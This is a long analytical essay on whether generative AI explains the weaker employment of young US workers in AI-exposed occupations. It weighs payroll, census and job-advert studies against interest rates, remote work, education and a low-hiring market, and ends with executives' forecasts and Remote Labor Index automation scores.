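The effect of automating use, where people hand tasks over to Claude, is large for the youngest workers (a coefficient of about −0.10) and shrinks steadily with age. With more recent Claude data, it is −8.4 points for the youngest. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason that higher interest rates, for example, would hurt young people most in occupations that hand tasks over to Claude. It is not conclusive, because occupations with a lot of automating use may have other things in common. The −3.7 estimate for overall use among the over-50s doesn't fit the idea that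 experienced workers are protected, but in the later data that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

Trends in annual base pay differ little by age or exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. New young hires in exposed jobs did not start on noticeably lower salaries. One possible reason is that employers are slow to cut pay. Another is that AI automates expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert tasks in others, and the effects on pay cancel out. ADP's salary figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs, so total pay may have adjusted in ways the data do not capture.

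### Book knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new graduate at an advertising agency may know how to lay out a media plan, but a colleague with 15 years' experience knows which client will reject it and why. If AI can lay out the plan, the graduate has less to offer, while the colleague can handle more clients.

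To test this, they had an OpenAI model read the descriptions of 7,514 ADP job titles and rate each from 1 to 10 for how much it relies on codified knowledge, and again for tacit knowledge. They averaged the ratings for each occupation and compared employment in occupations above and below the mean. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds but the result for young workers does not. This difference is hard to interpret because their definition of codified knowledge includes formal education, so the control may remove what they want to measure.

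Experiments seem to contradict this account, as they generally find that AI raises the productivity of inexperienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer a model in which both can be true. A firm's tasks run from simple to complex. Juniors do everything below a boundary b, and seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks, up to a point α, and speeds people up on the others, juniors more than seniors. Because juniors have gained more, the boundary moves up to b′ and they take over some senior tasks. The change in demand for junior labour is then

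ΔL = −(old junior hours on tasks 0 to α) + (change in junior hours on tasks α to b) + (new junior hours on tasks b to b′)

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take an hour a week, and juniors do the simplest 50. AI takes over ten of those, leaving juniors with 40 hours of work. It also makes them 25% more productive on the remaining tasks, which cuts the 40 hours to 32. Juniors then take over five tasks from seniors and spend an hour on each. Junior work falls from 50 hours to 37, although every junior is more productive than before. Experiments measure only the productivity gain, because they give people a fixed set of tasks. This model holds the firm's output constant, so it leaves out any extra sales that lower costs might bring.

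Hosseini and Lichtinger then looked for these changes in job adverts. They matched 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to O*NET tasks and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT. At firms adopting AI, the tasks most exposed to it became rarer in junior adverts, relative to other firms, but there was no such change in senior adverts. The result for juniors alone is only marginally significant, and the evidence for a difference between juniors and seniors is slightly stronger. They found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs, so the part of the model in which AI creates junior work has little support so far.

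### Whether ADP's firms are typical

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and workers in exposed occupations. Total employment at its firms rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls, probably in part because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. Young people who could not get a job at one of these firms may have found one elsewhere.

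Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is designed to represent the whole population. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles of jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the ADP data, growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed jobs. In the Census survey it was only 2.2 points lower, and the margin of error includes zero. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, barely changed this.

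The two sources disagree much more in some industries than in others:

| Industry group | Census survey | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.213 | −0.231 |
| Goods production | +0.057 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.049 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | +0.245 | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | −0.015 | −0.080 |

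The ADP and Census survey results nearly match in professional, information and financial services, where much white-collar work takes place. These industries employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and only 21.5% of those in the Census survey, but this difference in industry mix explains little of the discrepancy. By a rough calculation, applying the survey's industry shares to ADP's results reduces the average gap only from about −0.13 to −0.11. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others.

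Part of that contrast may come from the survey itself. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for 2024, which altered the weight it gives to different respondents. Counting every respondent equally cuts the gap from +0.245 to +0.112 and moves the figure for all industries from −0.022 to −0.047, still far short of ADP's −0.132. The 19% gap is therefore reasonable evidence about office-based industries, but multiplying it by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would probably greatly overstate the number of jobs lost.

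Government employment records provide better support than the survey. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link workers to their employers. It compares combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York, rather than occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. At about the same date, employment in the ADP data was 15% lower than if it had kept pace. Tucker also attributes the fall mainly to fewer hires, and finds the link between exposure and weaker junior employment in most sectors.

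The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is mostly not good news, because the rate can recover when employment shrinks. If an industry employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If hiring drops to 35 and employment to 88, the rate is again about 40%. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed slightly.

### Firms that adopt AI

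None of this establishes that AI caused the decline. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes its results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, use other exposure scores, or control for interest rates and remote work. But it roughly halves when they control for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would come closer to isolating its effect, but the researchers couldn't do this because ADP removes firms' identities from the data. As a partial substitute, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with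 the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not, using LinkedIn CVs and job adverts from the data company Revelio Labs. They searched nearly 199 million adverts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those seeking people to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025, which gave them 10,433 adopters among 281,111 firms. As a check, they looked at how workers describe their own jobs on LinkedIn and found that mentions of AI rose much faster at adopters than at other firms.

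From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Over the next six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to the others. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter also shows a decline of about 9%, which rules out any cause that affected a firm's whole staff equally. Within adopters, the junior losses were in the occupations most exposed to AI.

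The decline again came from lower hiring. Adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, and about one fewer junior left each quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, but they measure it against an average of 5.06 junior hires that appears to cover all firms, most of them small. Adopters averaged about 30 new hires a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the paper's other results better. A net loss of three juniors a quarter for six quarters is about 18 people, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

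Adopters, however, are larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and over half are in the information sector or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopters had been especially sensitive to interest rates before 2022, and their comparisons allow for trends within each industry. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that had already decided to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it. Their measure of adoption misses firms whose staff use chatbots without a company project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

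Evidence from Scandinavia is mixed. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Lodefalk and colleagues found that in Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age in Denmark, but that it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish result weakens the case that AI is responsible, because the losses should then be larger at firms that promote it.

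The timing is another difficulty, because junior employment at adopters started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out. Most of these firms did not advertise for AI specialists until later: the number of new adopters peaked at 456 in August 2023 and then ran at about 400 a month to the end of 2024. When Hosseini and Lichtinger measured from each firm's first advert instead of by calendar date, junior employment was stable for the two years before the advert, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was down 8% after two years. That is better evidence for an effect of AI, although the date of an advert is only a rough guide to when a firm started using the technology.

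Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that junior hiring fell early because employers acted on what they expected AI to do. A firm that thinks it will need fewer juniors in two years can avoid layoffs by hiring fewer now. Consistent with this, mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. The researchers cannot test this explanation with their data, but they point out that junior hiring may recover if employers overestimated how soon AI could do this work.

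## The case that interest rates, remote work and the pandemic explain the decline

Hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, when very few employers had a generative AI tool that could do office work. Economists who doubt that AI is to blame point to higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic boom, remote work, trouble in the graduate job market and a general hiring freeze. All of these could hit office jobs especially hard. Office jobs also score high on AI exposure, so it is difficult to separate the effects of these factors from AI's.

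### Interest rates and the date of the slowdown

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, used 238 million US job adverts to date the slowdown. Adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in forty years. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November.

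Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that companies could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers in the ADP payroll data had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened its programming interface to ChatGPT's model only that March, and didn't sell a version of ChatGPT with data protection for large companies until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion.

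A hiring slump that affects all ages could explain why the young suffered most. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with this, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

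The same arithmetic shows that the gap can widen even if its cause does not get stronger. If the occupation permanently hires 20% fewer 22-year-olds, the young group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four, and no older group shrinks until the fifth year. In practice, young workers change jobs often, so their numbers would adjust faster than this. Hiring would also have to stay low throughout.

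Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford followed up their ADP study with a reply in February 2026, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Jobs with high AI exposure were less sensitive to rates on average, largely because occupations such as construction respond strongly to rates and have little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both the more and the less rate-sensitive halves of occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research by Zens and colleagues in support of their own argument, because it found that rate increases hurt workers in easily automated tasks more than others.

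In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm and month and found that the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They accept that factors other than AI explain at least part of the earlier decline.

Their August 2026 paper tests the main rival explanations by adding controls, which in effect compare occupations with similar rate sensitivity, for example. The table shows, in percentage points, how much lower employment growth was from November 2022 to June 2026 for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile than for those in the least exposed. It covers one sample of firms with records since 2018 and another of firms with records since 2021. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

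| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15.2* | −18.5* |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3* | −17.1* |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Rates, adverts offering remote work and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for rate sensitivity barely changes the result. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that Zens and colleagues estimated sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. The 2022 increases may have affected software and finance in ways those estimates miss. Meng and Chen tried their own rate measure and found it too weak to rule monetary policy in or out.

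*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment benefit records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker claims benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This probability is usually 20% to 80% lower in groups highly exposed to AI, such as computing, than in groups with little exposure, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. The risk in exposed groups did not keep rising after the release. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, but it cannot explain why the risk for office administrators and lawyers showed a similar early rise.

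Frank and colleagues also tested the interest-rate explanation directly. When their model leaves out interest rates, exposed occupations do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When they let exposed occupations respond to the Fed's rate, the ChatGPT effect is no longer significant and explains almost none of the remaining variation. This test is limited because the Fed's rate rose from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023. High rates and chatbots therefore arrived within months of each other, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. Benefit claims also miss almost all forgone hiring, which accounts for most of the losses in the ADP data.

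Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers acted on their expectations of AI, which might also explain a decline that began before ChatGPT, but Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that counts against this. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

US tax law also changed at about the same time. From 2022, Section 174 required companies to deduct domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. This made developers more expensive in the short run. Frank and colleagues offer the tax change only as a hypothesis, and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. It can't fully explain the decline, because the ADP gap is almost as large when technology firms are excluded and essentially the same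 when computer occupations are excluded.

### The pandemic boom

Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, which economists call a pre-trend. The most detailed measurement comes from the ADP sample that starts in 2018. It tracks employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed:

| Date | Relative position, percentage points |
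|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | about +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 |

The position of exposed jobs relative to others has fallen about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic baseline. The gain came partly from a slump in other jobs. During the pandemic, hiring fell less and separations fell more in exposed jobs than in others, because jobs that could be done on a laptop were safer than restaurant jobs. The advantage disappeared as the rest of the economy reopened.

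The decline continued for more than three years after late 2022, including a period when interest rates levelled off and then fell. If interest rates, remote work and the pandemic fully explained the decline, it should have stopped in late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that lasting changes affecting young workers are more likely causes than the business cycle.

The pandemic explanation could still hold in a modified form. Firms may have hired too many beginners in 2021 and 2022 and needed fewer since. Most of those recruits would now be in their late twenties, so if firms had kept them, employment in exposed jobs should have grown unusually fast at that age. In the ADP data, growth among 26- to 30-year-olds was about five points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence against overhiring,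 because many recruits will have changed occupation or employer. Alternatively, 2018 and 2019 may be the wrong baseline. Two years of data are too few to show whether young people were already losing ground in these jobs before the pandemic. The pandemic may also have changed something permanently, most obviously where people work.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of what researchers attribute to AI is caused by working from home. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback on their work, and young engineers benefited most. The same team separately estimates that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates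 since 2019.

Their model treats a junior hire as an investment. Let F be the value that one more senior worker adds in a year, and ψF the value that one more junior adds after subtracting the senior time spent supervising. Wages are w_S and w_J, r is the firm's discount rate, δ_S and δ_J are the rates at which seniors and juniors leave, and λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors. The long-run value of each hire to the firm is then

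V_S = (F − w_S) / (r + δ_S)

V_J = (ψF − w_J + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ_J)

If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, juniors make up V_J / (V_J + V_S) of new hires. Remote work lowers ψ because supervision takes longer, and it lowers λ because juniors learn more slowly.

In an invented example, a senior brings in $20,000 a year more than she costs, the interest rate r is 5%, and 10% of seniors leave each year, so the value of a senior hire, V_S, is about $133,000. A junior brings in $5,000 a year more than he costs, juniors become seniors at a yearly rate λ of 25%, and 20% leave each year. The value of a junior hire, V_J, is then about $77,000, and juniors make up 37% of hires. Now suppose that remote work cuts the junior's annual surplus to $2,000 and λ to 20%. V_J falls to about $64,000 and the junior share of hires falls to 32%, even though no task has been automated.

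To test this, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires from online CVs and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered it. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by remote-work exposure and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77. They first estimated the effect of each type of exposure separately, then included both in the same model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires after 2022 for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

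| Exposure and data | On its own | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When analyzed separately, AI exposure seems to matter about as much as remote work. When the two are analyzed together, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI exposure loses about 70% of its effect. Financial analysts and carpenters are about two standard deviations apart on remote work, and by 2025 that gap corresponds to roughly one in 20 hires moving from junior to senior. The result holds when any one broad occupation group is dropped, and in 15 of 16 combinations of country and method. The exception is one UK comparison, where both effects are significant.

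They also matched firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The share of openings going to beginners fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms offering remote work than at their matches. This is the strongest part of the paper. There is no equivalent record of which firms adopted AI, so the test measures remote work by what firms did, but AI only by a score of what it could do. Simulations suggest that random errors in the AI score would rarely produce such a result, but they do not cover systematic errors, such as a score that is out of date for only some occupations.

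Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the study did not convince him because it measures remote work very indirectly and AI use even less well. He does not defend the AI explanation either, and says employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make.

The Stanford researchers could not reproduce the result. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Exposed young workers also lost ground in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the rival method as closely as they could, AI exposure was still associated with a falling junior share of hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since ADP has payroll records and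 Lambert and Schindler use CVs and job adverts. The studies also define beginners differently. The payroll analysis uses age, while the CV analysis mostly uses seniority inferred from job titles and work history. If a firm replaced a 24-year-old "associate" with a 24-year-old "senior associate", it would be hiring fewer juniors by seniority but just as many by age.

Remote work may also have made it easier for firms to adopt AI. The economist David Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine tasks that software could read, making them easier to automate. Earlier research found that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. If remote work did help AI spread, a model that attributes the whole decline to remote work would count some of AI's effect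 as remote work's.

### Education

Education is the only control that changes the ADP result much. With interest rates and remote work added, the remaining gap is 8.0 points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the original estimate.

The interpretation depends on why education matters. Education may be a confounder, linked both to AI exposure and to losses among young workers that AI did not cause. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling. If employers find these graduates less prepared, junior hiring would fall most in graduate jobs, and controlling for education would rightly remove that part of the fall.

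Education may instead be the channel through which AI affects employment. If AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, beginners in jobs that need a degree are the most vulnerable, so controlling for degrees removes much of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range.

Jobs that don't need a degree help separate the effect of AI from problems specific to graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, employment of young people grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed, and this difference is visible up to age 30. Worse-prepared graduates cannot explain it. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young people fell overall and differed little by AI exposure, as it would if the graduate job market were weak across the board.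 The comparison among these occupations is also limited, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates.

Frank and colleagues favour a broad slump in the graduate job market as the explanation. They followed more than ten million people on LinkedIn and found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes, months before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes were also getting a smaller share of well-paid jobs generally. The researchers also used university syllabuses to measure how far each graduate's courses covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. This is hard to reconcile with AI making a university education less valuable, though the effects are small and students choose their own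 courses. Other results in the same analysis fit the AI explanation better, including a fall of about 70% in the pay premium for starting in a more exposed occupation after ChatGPT's release.

### A job market with little hiring

The broadest alternative explanation is that employers are hiring few people of any kind. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which workers are fairly safe in their jobs but people without jobs struggle to find them. This hurts the young most. It may hurt young people in exposed jobs more than others their age, because more of those in exposed jobs start work after university, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that it is a sufficient explanation, because they find a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

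Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, also found little sign of AI in overall unemployment figures. According to the economist Noah Smith's *AI and jobs, again*, published on Noahpinion, they compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers using five measures of exposure. They found no detectable difference on three measures and a gap of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on the other two. However, unemployment figures leave out young people who never entered the workforce. Meng and Chen cite later work from the think tank that finds weaker employment among young adults with and without degrees, which fits a general slump better than one confined to graduates.

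Smith's other objection to the first version of the ADP study is that a software company that needs fewer engineers might hire fewer 22-year-olds, but has no obvious reason to hire more 40-year-olds. He argues that some group will do worse than the rest in any three-year period, so blaming AI requires a reason to have expected in advance that this group would do worse. The idea that AI complements experience is such a reason, but it gained attention only after the pattern appeared.

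Meng and Chen checked whether the pattern is new by applying today's exposure scores to earlier recessions. They used government records of employment by industry in the 21 states with data for all three periods, and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. The figures are changes in employment in log points.

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
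| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers minus the same gap among older workers. This difference is nearly the same in all three periods, and generative AI cannot have caused it in 2001 or 2008. Losses concentrated among young workers in exposed industries are therefore not, on their own, evidence that AI is the cause.

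Unlike the two earlier periods, the recent one has not included a US recession. Older workers lost jobs in exposed industries in both recessions but not this time, although their recent gain is within the margin of error. Meng and Chen calculated the same gap for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, outside the 2007–2009 recession, and nearly all fell between −8 and +8. The recent gap of −17.8 is well outside that range. But when they shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the recent gap may partly reflect trouble in particular sectors.

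### Which explanations survive

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably account for much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023, but they are poor explanations for what came later. In the government's industry records, the extra loss for young workers in exposed industries doubled from about 8 log points between 2023 and mid-2025 to about 16 in the second half of 2025. The household survey shows almost no gap until mid-2025 and a gap of about 13 points from then to September 2026, though that estimate is fragile. In both sources, most of the damage came when rates were no longer rising and AI tools had become much more capable. Much of the evidence for the rival explanations stops before then. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and Frank and colleagues' job histories end in December 2024.

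Remote work and a weak graduate job market are harder to dismiss, because both have lasted as long as the decline. Controlling for degrees leaves roughly half of the gap in the 2018 sample and a third in the 2021 sample, so a graduate slump could plausibly explain a large part of it. Low hiring in general also makes any other shock, including AI, worse for beginners.

Better measures of each occupation's exposure to AI would not settle what caused the decline. Lambert and Schindler, like Frank and colleagues, call for records of which firms use AI, linked to those firms' employees. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers would need to study firms that adopted one without the other. Companies that have ordered staff back to the office offer a partial test, since their junior hiring should recover if remote work caused the decline. Falling interest rates offer another,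 as long as researchers look at new hires rather than total employment, which takes years to adjust. Meng and Chen want data on whether an employer replaced a junior who left and, if not, whether it was using AI for that work before the junior left.

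## The case that white-collar job losses will be broad

Some AI company leaders and some researchers who test AI systems expect job losses to spread beyond beginners to experienced staff and most kinds of office work. If they are right, the cause of the 2022 and 2023 slowdown matters much less than what AI will be able to do by 2030.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that AI differs from earlier machines such as the electronic calculator. The calculator put people who did sums for a living out of work, but it could not do the jobs they retrained for. AI has general mental skills, so a system that could do all of today's remote work could probably also learn the jobs people moved into. That would weaken the usual remedy for automation, which is new work that machines cannot yet do.

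Office jobs also draw on similar skills. New recruits at a bank, a law firm and a consultancy all read documents, analyse them and write up what they found. A junior bank analyst who loses her job to AI and retrains in law would find much the same software in her new job. She could move into work with little exposure to AI, such as construction, but most of what she knows would be useless there.

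The argument also allows for a delay between AI becoming able to do the work and firms cutting staff, because firms need time to buy software, test it and reorganise. Unemployment could stay low for years and then rise quickly. This makes the view hard to test, because low unemployment today is equally consistent with the opposite view.

### Predictions from AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast. In a May 2025 interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected losses across technology, finance, law and consulting, and accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" them. About a week later, two Anthropic researchers predicted widespread automation of white-collar work within a few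 years, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*.

The US labour force is about 170 million people, so an unemployment rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work than in November 2026, and a rate of 20% would mean about 27 million more.

Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May he had changed his emphasis and the discussion had turned to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper work leads customers to buy more of it. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of its observed exposure measure, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) saw a sharp tension between the two men, but they can both be right,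 since McCrory described the present and Amodei a period that runs to May 2030.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, frames the question less starkly in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). He compares the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage, meaning the work they still do relatively well even if AI improves at everything. All of these people work for a company that sells AI. Forecasting that its product will replace staff may impress investors and customers, although it also invites regulation.

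### The Remote Labor Index

The strongest evidence that AI can do whole pieces of office work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test launched in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika and colleagues paid Upwork freelancers for samples of past work and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects they kept cover fields including architecture, video, graphic design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

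Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software as it goes) receives the brief and the files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three scores:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's.
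3. It is better than the professional's.

A majority of reviewers decides each project's score, and the automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect less agreement as AI's work improves.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
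| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

That is a rise from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months. The latest figure dates from the release of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic's smaller Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The top score has doubled about every three months, but it can't keep doing so because it would pass 100% within about four months.

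The early failures were often crude. Reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July the faults were subtler. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an engagement ring by Fable 5 that was far better than earlier agents' designs but had prongs too crude for professional work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

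Some of the improvement up to July came from changes in the test conditions rather than from newer models. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The gains are still real, because employers can use the same methods.

In July, the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. This supports the case for broad job losses because it suggests that the length of a project alone doesn't protect the people who do it. Agents still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

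### Why a finished project is not a lost job

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out work that is hard to test, including direct contact with clients, physical labour and work whose results take a long time to appear. It also leaves out projects that need a team. Upwork has 64 categories of work, of which Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 eligible and covered 23. The agents start with a complete written brief, whereas much of an employee's job is finding out what the brief should be. An agent that scored 100% could therefore still be a poor replacement for an account manager.

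A success rate of 41% also leaves the client to find out which 41% succeeded. Reviewers have a professional's version to compare with, and a client doesn't. Suppose a client gives the project to an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unusable. Let P be the freelancer's price, p the chance that the agent succeeds, c the cost of running it and k the cost of checking its work. Trying the agent first costs c + k + (1 − p)P on average, so it saves money if

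c + k < pP

The table shows how much the client could afford to spend on running the agent and checking its work.

| Success rate | Median project ($200) | Average project ($633) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

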